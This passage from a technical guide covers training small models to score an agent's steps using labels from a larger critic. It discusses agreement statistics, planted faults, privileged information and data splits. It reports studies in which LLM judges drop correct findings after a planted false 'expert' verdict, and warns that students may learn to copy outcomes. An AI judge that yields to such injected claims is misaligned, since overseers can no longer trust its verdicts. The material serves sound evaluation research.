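| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The critic found only 2 of the 20 bad steps. It agreed with people on 174 of the 200 steps, or 87%, but a critic that labelled every step GOOD would have agreed with them on 90%.

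Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here people label 90% of the steps GOOD and the critic labels 95% GOOD, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. Kappa is $(0.87 - 0.86)/(1 - 0.86)$, or about 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of annotators in AgentProcessBench agreed on 89.1% of steps, only slightly more than in this example, but their kappa was 0.767 because their labels were much more evenly split. CriticSearch reports roughly 80% agreement between its best labeller and people, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the searches were good.

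Kappa is still a single number that changes with the mix of labels, so it helps to also report the share of bad steps caught and the share of good steps wrongly flagged. In the example, these are 10% and 4%.

### Having people label a sample

To check a critic's labels fairly, people need the same definition of a good step and the same information as the critic, including the outcome if the critic sees it. Two people should label each step independently, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement a developer can reasonably expect from the critic.

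Annotators should also work without seeing the critic's labels. Those who labelled *AgentProcessBench* could consult labels from three language models, although they were told to verify every step themselves. A separate group later relabelled 100 trajectories without the model labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, while the original annotators had agreed with each other on 89.1%. *AgentProcessBench* concludes that the model labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. But mild anchoring could also produce the five-point gap, and the comparison cannot rule it out.

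A sample of 400 steps measures an agreement rate of 80% to within about four points either way if the steps are independent. Steps from the same trajectory are correlated, particularly under an error-propagation rule, so 400 steps from 100 trajectories give a more precise estimate than 400 from ten. Rare labels need oversampling because estimates from a few examples are imprecise. In the table above, the catch rate of 2 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 32%. Failed trajectories contain more bad steps, so a developer can sample extra failed trajectories and then reweight the results to match the normal mix of failures and successes.

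The human labels in AgentProcessBench can also be used for training. In a small experiment, reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled trajectories raised a model's step accuracy from 55.3% to 74.6% on the other 200. Each task has five trajectories, so unless the split kept all five together, some of that gain may come from having seen the same tasks in training.

Human labels are still opinions about what a step contributed. The direct test would be to replay the trajectory with a different action at that step, but replays take a lot of compute and give noisy results. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, using agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a reported issue. They ran 1,901 replays over 12.7 hours to estimate the effects of 190 steps. Only 5.3% of the estimates were significant at the 5%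 level, about what chance alone would give, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Jung and colleagues had more success with replays, but they tested segments that a language model had already picked out as likely turning points. Replays can therefore confirm a few important labels, but they are a poor way to check a whole data set.

### Planting known faults

A cheaper way to get labels that are certain to be correct is to insert a known error into a good trajectory. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this in a simulated support desk, where an agent handles refund requests using seven tools. A script that follows the correct procedure produces the clean runs. Software then makes one edit to a run, such as deleting the eligibility check before a refund, and reruns the remaining calls so that every observation is what the tools actually returned. The test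 set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

Every faulty run has a clean parent, so Mohammadi can separate a judge's ability to detect faults from its general tendency to flag runs. The paired difference is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
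|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Four types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that is given only the request and the reply cannot detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals they were made from exactly as often. When the same model was also given the steps and told to check each one, it found all 200 faults.

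The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs and was right about 297 of them. Its raw agreement was 74%, but its kappa was slightly below zero, which is no better than chance. It still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 correct detections. A model can therefore be useless for detecting whether a run went wrong and still be informative about where. An outcome-aware critic is given the task's outcome, so locating errors matters more for it than detecting failure, but it must also avoid flagging errors in good trajectories.

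The judge's results depended on its instructions as well as on the information it was given. When the 14B judge saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired difference on the four hidden types fell from +1.00 to +0.69. A judge told to check each step could still miss faults in the reply. One fault type adds an invented promise to the end of an otherwise correct reply. The step-checking judge caught a false offer of a voucher all eight times but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 attempts.

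Many of these faults would also show that the definition of a good step is incomplete. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still got the correct refund or escalation. A critic that credits steps only for their contribution to the outcome could reasonably not penalise a skipped eligibility check in those runs. If the developer wants the student to penalise skipped checks, the critic's rules must require steps to follow procedure.

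A developer can test a step-labelling critic by submitting the original and edited versions of a trajectory and comparing the labels on the edited step. The critic should label the original step GOOD and the edited one BAD. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine edits suitable for agent trajectories, including corrupting an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that does not exist and appending repeated steps. The paper reports no results for agents, but its list is a useful starting point and includes repeated steps, which a critic must catch in the Tokarev episode.

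Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all cases of stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in a matching run. A low catch rate on planted faults is therefore enough to reject the critic, but a high one doesn't show that it will catch natural faults.

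### Repeating the critic on identical input

Before testing what changes a critic's labels, a developer needs to know how often they change when the input stays the same. The simplest way to measure this is to label a few hundred trajectories twice with the same prompt and settings and count the differences. This inconsistency also limits how closely the student can match the critic. If a single call gives each step its most common label 90% of the time, two calls will agree on only 82% of binary labels, and even a student that always predicts the most common label will match a single call on only 90%.

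Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, removes most of this variation but doesn't make the judgement more robust. Mohammadi ran his judges this way in August 2026 and again in October on a newer version of the software that served the models. The step-checking judge changed its verdict on 8 of 400 runs, while the judge that saw only the reply changed its verdict on 111. The reply-only judge had so little evidence to go on that a software update was enough to change its verdicts. Trying a few rewordings of the prompt can reveal this fragility earlier.

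### Judges that follow a stated verdict

An outcome-aware critic reads the result before it labels the steps, and what judges read easily sways them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured this in judges that could use tools to check an agent's work, for example by querying the database it had changed. They had each judge decide three times whether the agent had succeeded and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence that attributed the opposite verdict to a "domain expert".

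The table shows how many initially correct verdicts became wrong across five data sets. The last column gives the correlation between the number of turns a judge spent investigating and whether its verdict flipped.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Flipped by the note | Share flipped | Correlation with turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% | +0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% | −0.27 |
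| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% | −0.12 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% | +0.23 |

Opus-4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note was always wrong. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had migrated all 200 database rows correctly, then failed the run anyway and wrote that it deferred to the expert. In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge similarly found the right answer and then abandoned it.

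Flips increased with longer investigation for the Claude judges and decreased for the other two. The correlations are weak, and the judges chose how long to investigate, so difficult cases may explain both the extra turns and the extra flips. The result does show that tools alone do not eliminate flips.

This result may not fully carry over to a critic, because the note was false and concerned the whole run, whereas the outcome given to a critic is usually true. The clearest danger is a faulty checker that gives the critic a false outcome. In AgentEvolver, another language model scored the training attempts. If it wrongly marked a good attempt as failed, a critic might find mistakes that weren't there. In a second experiment, which is closer to step labelling, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet-4.6 failed trajectories and a list of seven or nine types of error. When a note stated that the trajectory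 contained all of them, Sonnet-4.6 marked up to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note was only a request to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. A critic's prompt should therefore state the outcome without suggesting what caused it.

Warnings help only partly. Telling Sonnet-4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts cut its harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which the note corrected wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges earlier scores for the same work and found that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the scores' influence in the case tested.

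### Swapping or hiding the outcome

The way to find out whether a particular critic copies the outcome is to change the outcome and leave the steps alone:

1. Label a few hundred trajectories twice with the true outcome, to measure noise.
2. Label them again with the outcome hidden. This means removing the reference answer and any final message that reveals the result.
3. Label them once more with the outcome reversed.
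4. Count the labels that changed, and how many moved towards the stated outcome.

Suppose 5% of labels change when the critic labels the same steps again with the same inputs, and 20% change when it is given the opposite outcome, nearly all of them towards that false outcome. Then roughly 15% of the labels follow the stated outcome. The direction of the changes supports this reading, because noise would have moved labels both ways.

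Some of these changes are reasonable. If the critic is told that 1755 is the wrong answer, it has some reason to doubt the search that produced it. The test is most informative for steps whose value does not depend on the result, such as the third Tokarev search, which is redundant whether the agent succeeds or fails. The developer can avoid false statements by also changing the agent's final answer to 1775 and marking the attempt as a failure. The trajectory and the outcome are then consistent, and the four searches are unchanged. The searches' labels should stay the same under CriticSearch's rules but change under AgentEvolver's, which differ for failures, so with AgentEvolver the test measures the effect of the rules and the critic together.

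Nobody appears to have published this exact test for agents' step labels, but two studies come close. In one, He and colleagues kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied whether it could see what happened after the step it was scoring. When the later steps were visible, the judge's chosen step moved later in 59 of 70 episodes, by about half the length of the trajectory on average. Two other judges shifted in the same direction on a subset of 23 episodes. With the full trajectory, the main judge chose a step that touched or revealed one of the correct files 90% of the time, although only 41% of steps did so. He and colleagues conclude that it was picking steps related to the answer rather than steps that caused the result. They had no reliable causal labels to compare with, so the experiment shows that hindsight changes the judge's choices but not whether it makes them worse.

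Fan and colleagues also gave their step scorer each episode's outcome, but their results were more reassuring. On ALFWorld, the kind of action explained several times as much of the variation in scores as the outcome did, and actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed episodes. Any developer can run this analysis on existing labels without extra model calls. It is weaker evidence than a swap, though, because successful episodes do contain better steps.

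### What filtering can and cannot remove

A developer can also improve the labels by labeling each step in three separate calls and keeping only the steps on which all three labels agree. If each call is independently wrong 20% of the time, all three will agree on 52% of steps, and only 1.5% of those labels will be wrong.

The calculation fails for mistakes that the critic makes every time. Suppose 10% of the steps are repeated searches, which the critic always labels GOOD, and the other 90% have the random errors just described.

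| Labels used | Steps kept | Wrong labels among them | Share of errors that are systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 100% | 28% | 36% |
| Three calls, unanimous only | 57% | 19% | 93% |

Filtering removes nearly all the random errors and none of the systematic ones. The errors that remain are consistent, so the student will learn them easily. The repeated searches also make up a larger share of the data after filtering. Mohammadi's results show that errors shared across runs are common. He ran the step-checking judge three times on each trajectory and took a majority vote, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three runs flagged anything.

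Filtering also discards steps unevenly. Labels from different calls tend to differ on difficult steps, and neutral steps are the most difficult, so strict filtering may leave the student with few examples of the class it most needs to learn. A gentler option is to down-weight disputed steps. If a share $q$ of the calls returns the more common of two labels, a weight of $2q - 1$ gives unanimous steps a weight of 1 and evenly split steps a weight of 0. With five calls, a four-to-one split gets 0.6 and a three-to-two split gets 0.2. This weighting penalises disagreement much more than DC-W2S's reliability score does.

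Finding shared errors requires a source of labels that makes different mistakes, such as people, planted faults or a critic from another model family. The filter that helped Zhang, Zheng and colleagues in mathematics applied this principle by comparing a language model's labels with results from repeated attempts. The usual remedy for a systematic error is to change the critic's instructions and relabel the affected steps. Some errors are simpler to fix in software. For instance, a short program can find exact repeats of an earlier search and correct their labels without calling the critic again.

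## Choosing what the small model may see, and what it cannot learn without hindsight

Even a critic that passes every check has read parts of the episode that its student may never see. A student that guides a running agent has only the prefix. If the student will only score finished trajectories, the developer can also include the later steps and the outcome. The student's input limits how closely it can match the critic, and the developer can work out part of that limit before training.

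### Three sources of error

Suppose the student scores steps from 0 (BAD) to 1 (GOOD) and gives the second Tokarev search only 0.6, although that search found the page naming Moscow State University. There are three possible reasons:

- Critic error: the critic wrongly labelled some similar searches BAD, and the student learned from those labels.
- Missing information: whether such a search helps depends on what the agent does with the page, and that comes after the prefix.
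- Fitting error: the prefix contains enough evidence for a higher score, but the student is too small, or had too few examples, to use it.

Better instructions for the critic reduce critic error, and a larger student or more labels reduce fitting error. None of these reduces the error caused by missing information, which shrinks only if the student gets more input or the critic's rules change.

### The best score a prefix allows

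Let $X$ be the prefix, $Y$ the critic's label (1 for GOOD, 0 for BAD) and $f(X)$ the student's score. Let $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ be the average label the critic would give this step if the policy continued from the same prefix many times. The student's mean squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(X)-f(X))^2\big]$$

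This follows from squaring $Y - f(X) = (Y - m(X)) + (m(X) - f(X))$. For a given prefix, the second bracket is fixed and the first averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

Training can change only the last term, the fitting error, which is zero when $f(X) = m(X)$. The best prefix-only student therefore predicts the average label for each prefix. The other term is the variance of the labels among episodes that share a prefix, and a larger student or more data cannot reduce it.

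Some of that variance would remain even if the student had hindsight, because the critic is not perfectly consistent. If $H$ is a piece of hindsight, such as the outcome, the law of total variance separates the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X,H)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,H]\mid X\big)\big]$$

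The last term is the extra loss from hiding $H$ from the student. Log loss, the usual loss for training a model to predict probabilities, is also minimized by the score $m(X)$. With log loss, the extra loss is the mutual information between the label and $H$ given the prefix, which measures how much $H$ would reduce uncertainty about the label.

These formulas leave out critic error because they compare the student with the critic, not with the correct labels. If $z(X)$ is the average correct label, even a perfectly fitted student is wrong by $m(X) - z(X)$. The critic's mistakes in opposite directions at the same prefix cancel in this difference, but consistent ones do not.

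### A worked example

Suppose half the episodes that continue from a certain prefix succeed, and the critic labels the step GOOD in 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The best score a student can give without knowing the outcome is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If it also knows the outcome, it can give 0.90 after a success and 0.20 after a failure.

| Student's input | Best score | Agreement with the critic | Squared error |
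|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | 0.55 | 55% | 0.2475 |
| Prefix and outcome | 0.90 or 0.20 | 85% | 0.125 |

To calculate agreement, we count a score above 0.5 as GOOD. The prefix-only student therefore always answers GOOD, which matches 55% of the labels. Its squared error is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. The other student's squared error is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 0.125. The difference, 0.1225, is the variance between outcomes, because the averages for success and failure each lie 0.35 from 0.55, and $0.35^2 = 0.1225$.

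More generally, if the chance of success is $p$ and the share of GOOD labels differs by $d$ between successes and failures, hiding the outcome adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the mean squared error. With $d = 0.7$, this increase falls from 0.1225 when half of episodes succeed to 0.044 when 90% do. Hiding the outcome therefore matters most while the result is still uncertain, usually early in an episode.

The size of $d$ depends partly on the critic's rules. AgentEvolver's rules differ for successes and failures, which makes $d$ large. Under CriticSearch's rules, the third Tokarev search is BAD whatever happens afterwards, so $d$ is zero for that step. The student can also recognise the repetition from the prefix. Labelling rules that depend as little as possible on how the episode ended are therefore better for training a prefix-only student.

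A student could reach 85% agreement by copying the outcome without reading any of the steps, so the figure is much less impressive than it looks. The outcome-swap test from the previous section can detect this shortcut in a student as well as in a critic.

### When the average helps

Part of what averaging removes from the critic's GOOD and BAD labels is luck, so a score of 0.55 for a step with either label is not necessarily a failure to learn. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her very good teammate Megan scores the winning goal. Training on that result alone would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. Over many games with different teammates, however, those mistakes would lower the average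 result.

A prefix-only student does this averaging because it trains on many similar prefixes with different endings. Suppose an agent guesses a founding year without searching, and 2% of such guesses are right. An outcome-aware critic might label the lucky guesses GOOD and the others BAD. The student's best score for guessing is then 0.02, which assesses guessing better than the label on any lucky attempt.

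For training the policy, the average can even replace the labels without changing the expected result. In a basic policy-gradient method, the update for a step is the step's score multiplied by $g$, the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. This direction depends only on what the agent had read and what it did, and both are in the prefix. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,Y] = \mathbb{E}[g\,m(X)]$$

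If the student fits $m(X)$ exactly for the current policy and the software uses the scores unchanged, the policy gets the same update on average as it would from the critic's scores, with less noise. In that case, missing information lowers the student's agreement with the critic but does not harm the policy. If the software standardises the scores within a group, as AgentEvolver does, the average updates are only approximately equal.

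Some kinds of hindsight can also remove luck from the credit an action gets. Mesnard and colleagues give an example in which Alice's team wins, and they compare the result with what one would have expected given how well her teammate Megan played. Megan's skill explains the win, so Alice gets almost no credit. They prove that this comparison introduces no bias if the hindsight is independent of the agent's action, given what came before, and that it never makes the estimate of the action's advantage noisier. For a search agent, an outage of the search engine could meet this condition, but the outcome does not, because the agent's actions help determine it. If the expected result took the final result into account, the two would always be equal, and no action would get any credit.

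### When the average misleads

Like a Monte Carlo label, the average can measure how promising the agent's position is instead of what the step contributed. Suppose the critic's rates of 90% and 20% hold at every prefix. The best score is then $0.2 + 0.7p$, which depends only on $p$, the chance of success. A redundant search by an agent that will succeed 90% of the time scores 0.83, while a search that raises the chance of success from 5% to 20% on a very hard question scores only 0.34.

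Work on mathematical reasoning offers a way to fix such scores. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) trains a model to predict this probability and credits each step with the change in the prediction from the previous prefix to the current one. In the example, the redundant search would get 0 and the useful one 0.105.

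But subtracting the previous score is a mistake if the critic's labels already measure each step's contribution. CriticSearch's rules would label the first two Tokarev searches Good, and a student that reproduced those labels perfectly would score both 1. The difference would be 0, so the second search would get no credit. Before deciding whether to subtract, a developer can check whether the student's scores for steps known to be redundant rise with the agent's chance of success.

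Averaging also misleads when the student reads less than the agent did, as it would if a developer gave it only the latest step to save money. The third Tokarev search would then look like a new search that found the right university, and the student would give it the average score for such searches. The policy-gradient argument fails here too, because the agent's action depended on earlier steps that the student could not read. The student should get at least everything the agent had when it acted.

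Finally, an average cannot explain a particular episode. A developer who wants to know why one attempt failed gets no help from a score of 0.55 for the decisive step, even if that score is the best possible prediction.

### Learning with privileged information

Statisticians studied this situation long before language-model agents existed. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called it learning using privileged information, in which each training example comes with extra information that will be unavailable when the model is in use. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting, before an operation, how the patient will be three weeks after it. Hospital records of past patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. These records could help train the model, even though a new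 patient has none. They also give the example of predicting an exchange rate, with later rates from historical data used in training.

Vapnik and Izmailov describe how privileged information can speed up learning. If a classifier can separate the training examples without error, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Otherwise, the error shrinks towards its limit in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching a bound of the same order takes 320 examples at the faster rate and 100,000 at the slower one. They show that a teacher who could say exactly how difficult each example is would give the student the faster rate even when the examples can't be separated without error. The student's rule still uses only the ordinary input, so privileged information can reduce the number of examples needed to approach the best such rule, but cannot make that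 rule more accurate.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this idea with distillation. In their method, a teacher learns from the privileged information and produces soft labels, which are probabilities instead of definite answers. The student then learns from the ordinary input by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\,\ell(s_i, f(x_i))$$

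where $y_i$ is the true label of example $i$, $s_i$ the teacher's soft label, $f(x_i)$ the student's prediction and $\ell$ the loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far the student imitates the teacher. A student of an outcome-aware critic usually has no true step labels, so it has to rely entirely on imitation, with $\lambda = 1$.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested this with four simulations that also used $\lambda = 1$. Each had 200 training examples with 50 ordinary variables. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

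| Privileged information | Teacher | Student without it | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the class boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The input without its noise | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three variables that matter, the same in every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The three variables that matter, different in each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The teacher helped when it revealed a rule that the student could apply to its own input. Learning that only three fixed variables matter is like learning from a critic that repeated searches are useless, because the student can detect the repetition in the prefix. The noise in the second simulation is more like luck after the step. The teacher had the clean input, but the student could not infer the noise from its own input. Even with unlimited training data, the student could not have exceeded 75% in that simulation.

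Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) doubt that the method helps much in practice (*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*). When they repeated the first simulation with more data, the distilled student stayed at 95%, while the student without privileged information rose from 87% with 200 examples to 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. They also tested recent methods on four real data sets, from areas including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, and found no improvement over a model trained without privileged information.

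Their criticism applies only partly to step scoring, because the student in their experiments could learn from true labels without a teacher, whereas an agent's steps come unlabeled. The trajectory's outcome is a readily available substitute, but it teaches the student to predict success rather than each step's contribution. The results do suggest that a critic whose labels closely follow the outcome may add little once a developer has thousands of trajectories.

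### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

Privileged information can fail to transfer even if the teacher never makes a mistake. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves this for a teacher and a student that both generate answers. The task is to write a string of $T$ identical bits. The student picks every bit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten bits.

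The teacher reads the student's finished string and recommends the student's last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote a string by this rule, all the bits would match and it would succeed every time. But before the student writes its last bit, that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so averaged over all endings, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at every position. The student already writes them equally often, so distillation doesn't change its behavior.

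The proof is about policies, and only part of it carries over to scorers. Feng and colleagues show that the best student reproduces the teacher's average recommendation for each prefix and loses the rest of the teacher's knowledge. Scorers average in the same way, since replacing the actions with two labels gives the log-loss result above. A critic can also be as unhelpful as their teacher. If it labelled each bit GOOD when that bit matched the final one, the best prefix-only score would be 0.5 for every bit before the final one, so the scores could not guide the policy there.

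The same task has the opposite result under a more natural labelling rule, where the critic labels every bit GOOD if the whole string succeeds and BAD otherwise. For strings of three bits, the best prefix-only student scores the first bit 0.25, a matching second bit 0.5 and a matching third bit 1. Any bit that breaks the pattern scores 0. A policy that chose the higher-scoring bit each time would always succeed. The student can therefore learn which choices keep success possible without being able to predict the last bit.

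The proof therefore shows that an accurate critic alone does not guarantee a useful student, but it does not show that distilling step scores must fail. Feng and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for policies. If the teacher's recommendations raise the student's chance of success on average at a given prefix, that improvement remains after the averaging.

Experiments with mathematics policies also suggest that hindsight alone adds little. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.7B model whose teacher was a copy of the model with access to a reference solution. Letting the teacher also read the student's complete attempt raised average accuracy by 0.6 points. Training the teacher without showing it the attempt raised accuracy by 0.1 points, and doing both raised it by 5.6 points, from 42.8% to 48.4%. The training rewarded the teacher for reaching correct answers but penalised it for straying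 too far from what the student would write.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that had a reference solution with teachers that did not. For one small model, much of the improvement came without any reference, and the most helpful kind of reference added 1.3 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For another, a full reference added 2 points at one checkpoint. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this kind of training, adds that a teacher with too much information can teach shortcuts that the student cannot use later. A scorer has the easier task of judging an action, so it may do better than these results suggest.

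### Choosing between the two designs

| | Prefix-only student | Outcome-aware student |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Steps up to the one it scores | Whole trajectory and its outcome |
| Use | Running agents and finished trajectories | Finished trajectories only |
| Best possible score | Average label over the possible endings | Average label for the ending that occurred |
| Main risk | Scoring the agent's position instead of the step | Copying the outcome |
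| If the policy improves | Correct scores change | Correct scores change less |

The last row supports the outcome-aware design when the scores will be used to train a policy. In the worked example, suppose the policy improves until it succeeds 80% of the time from the same prefix. The correct prefix-only score rises from 0.55 to 0.76, so a prefix-only student with frozen weights becomes wrong even though the critic's rules have not changed. The correct outcome-aware scores remain 0.90 and 0.20, as long as the critic's labeling rates for successes and for failures each stay the same.

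The closest comparison of the two kinds of input comes from mathematics. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary scorer, which reads a solution from the beginning, with one that reads the steps in reverse order and so scores each step after reading the later ones. A small network weights the two scores. On a test of finding the first error in a solution, the combination raised the average F1 score from 24.6 to 30.2 and added about 5% to the running time. The reverse reader was more useful for early steps and the ordinary one for late steps, which fits the theory that missing information matters most early on.

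The gains ranged from 0.1 to 19.6 points across 12 combinations of data set and training loss. Part of the improvement may come from combining two scorers, regardless of what they read. Hindsight could also be more valuable for agents than this comparison suggests, because an agent's later steps contain new observations from the environment, while the later steps of a mathematical solution show only the student's own reasoning.

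Some methods for language-model agents already use the finished trajectory to assign credit, but they don't distill a critic. *RELACE* (2026) computes the policy's probability of each action twice, first from the original context and then with the episode's final observation added. *HISR* (2026) similarly compares the policy with a second model that also reads the later steps. Both follow *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which posed the question as "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?"

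The final observation may not be enough to assign credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a task of 100 steps in which an early action leads to one of two branches. In one branch the last action determines the reward, while in the other the reward depends on a coin toss. Both branches end with the same observation, so the 2019 method cannot distinguish them and fails to credit the choice of branch. An outcome-aware student should therefore also see the steps between the action and the final observation.

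A developer can also give the student the reference answer without the later steps or the outcome. This answer exists before the attempt begins, so it contains no information about how the attempt turns out. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reference determined by the question adds no information beyond the question itself, although it can make the prediction easier for a limited model. For example, a small student is unlikely to know when Moscow State University was founded, so giving it the year could help it judge the search results.

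Wu and colleagues tested this with models that predict whether a partly written mathematical solution will end in the right answer. For 128 problems, they sampled eight continuations from each of three points in a solution. Access to the reference solution made predictions worse 20% of the way through and better at 80%. It did not improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Still, a policy trained using a model with the reference averaged 55.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 53.5% using a model without it. A reference answer is therefore worth trying when the student will score training tasks, but a student that depends on one cannot guide an agent on new questions.

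Guiding a running agent may require an even shorter input than the prefix. When Choudhury's agent chooses among 16 candidate actions, it has not carried out any of them, so it has no resulting observations. The second Tokarev search, for example, looks much less valuable before its results arrive. A student trained only on complete steps would have learned to rely on observations that are missing when the agent chooses. The developer should either train the student on inputs that end with the action or use it only after each step, to decide whether the agent should continue or go back.

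The input can also reveal the ending by accident. A heading such as "step 3 of 4" reveals the episode's length, which hints at the outcome because failed attempts often run until they reach the limit. A summary written after the episode can reveal even more. The usual process reward model design prevents one kind of leak. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes, the developer inserts a marker after each step, and the model produces its score at the marker. Standard language models process text from left to right, so the score cannot depend on later steps. An outcome-aware student instead needs the whole trajectory and its outcome placed before the point where it starts scoring.

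In the two studies closest to the full procedure, ARCO's students scored steps from the prefix, while SeekJudge's student judged whether the agent had succeeded, which requires the finished attempt. The studies used different tasks and critics, so their results do not show which design is better. A student that will ever guide a running agent must work from the prefix alone. If the student will only score finished trajectories, it makes sense to train a prefix-only student and an outcome-aware one on the same labels, and to keep the outcome-aware one only if it is better at ranking steps within the same trajectory. Those steps all share one outcome, so a student cannot rank them by copying it.

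## Training the small model

Training the student is mostly ordinary supervised learning, but agents' trajectories complicate it because steps from the same task resemble one another and a single trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens. The developer also has to decide what kind of output the student should produce.

### Collecting and splitting the data

The student will have to score both clumsy and skilled behaviour, so its training data should contain both. The simplest way to get them is to run several models, or several checkpoints of the policy, on the same tasks and keep the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for search agents in *SRR-Judge*, running four models on 6,050 questions. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.1, then rated every step five times on a scale of 1 to 5, and the majority rating became the label. They trained a smaller model,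 QwQ-32B, to produce the rating, an explanation and an improved version of the step.

DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each step from the history before it, without access to the outcome. The researchers then filtered out trajectories whose average rating conflicted with the correctness of the final answer. This removes some bad labels, but it also removes lucky successes and failed attempts made up mostly of good steps, where step labels add the most information beyond the outcome. On 3,736 new trajectories, the student's average ratings correlated more strongly with correctness (0.479) than its teacher's did. This result is less impressive because the filter had selected the training data for that same correlation.

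In a fairer comparison, each model rated and rewrote the steps of an untrained QwQ-32B agent. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With the student | With DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 5.4 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 46.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 |

The student achieved about 60% of its teacher's improvement on two benchmarks and all of it on the third. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the agent, the student lowered its scores by 3.7 to 6.0 points, even though the training data included DeepSeek's trajectories. Either poor rating or poor rewriting could explain the drop. Including a strong policy's trajectories in the training data therefore does not guarantee that the student can supervise that policy.

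The developer should split the data by task, keeping all attempts at a task, and any near-copies of the task, on the same side of the split. If a random split sends 90% of steps to training and 10% to testing, almost every test step has neighbours from its own trajectory in the training set, and their labels may reveal how the episode ended. Splitting by trajectory can also leak information. With eight attempts at the Tokarev question in the training set, the student could memorise that pages about Moscow State University are labelled GOOD, then score well on a ninth attempt without having learned anything about searching.

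*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* warns that reward models trained for one domain often fail to generalise across tasks or environments, so a developer who plans to use the student elsewhere should also hold out an entire environment. For the same reason, adding tasks usually helps more than adding attempts at each task. In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicate trajectories and kept at most ten per question.

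### What the student outputs

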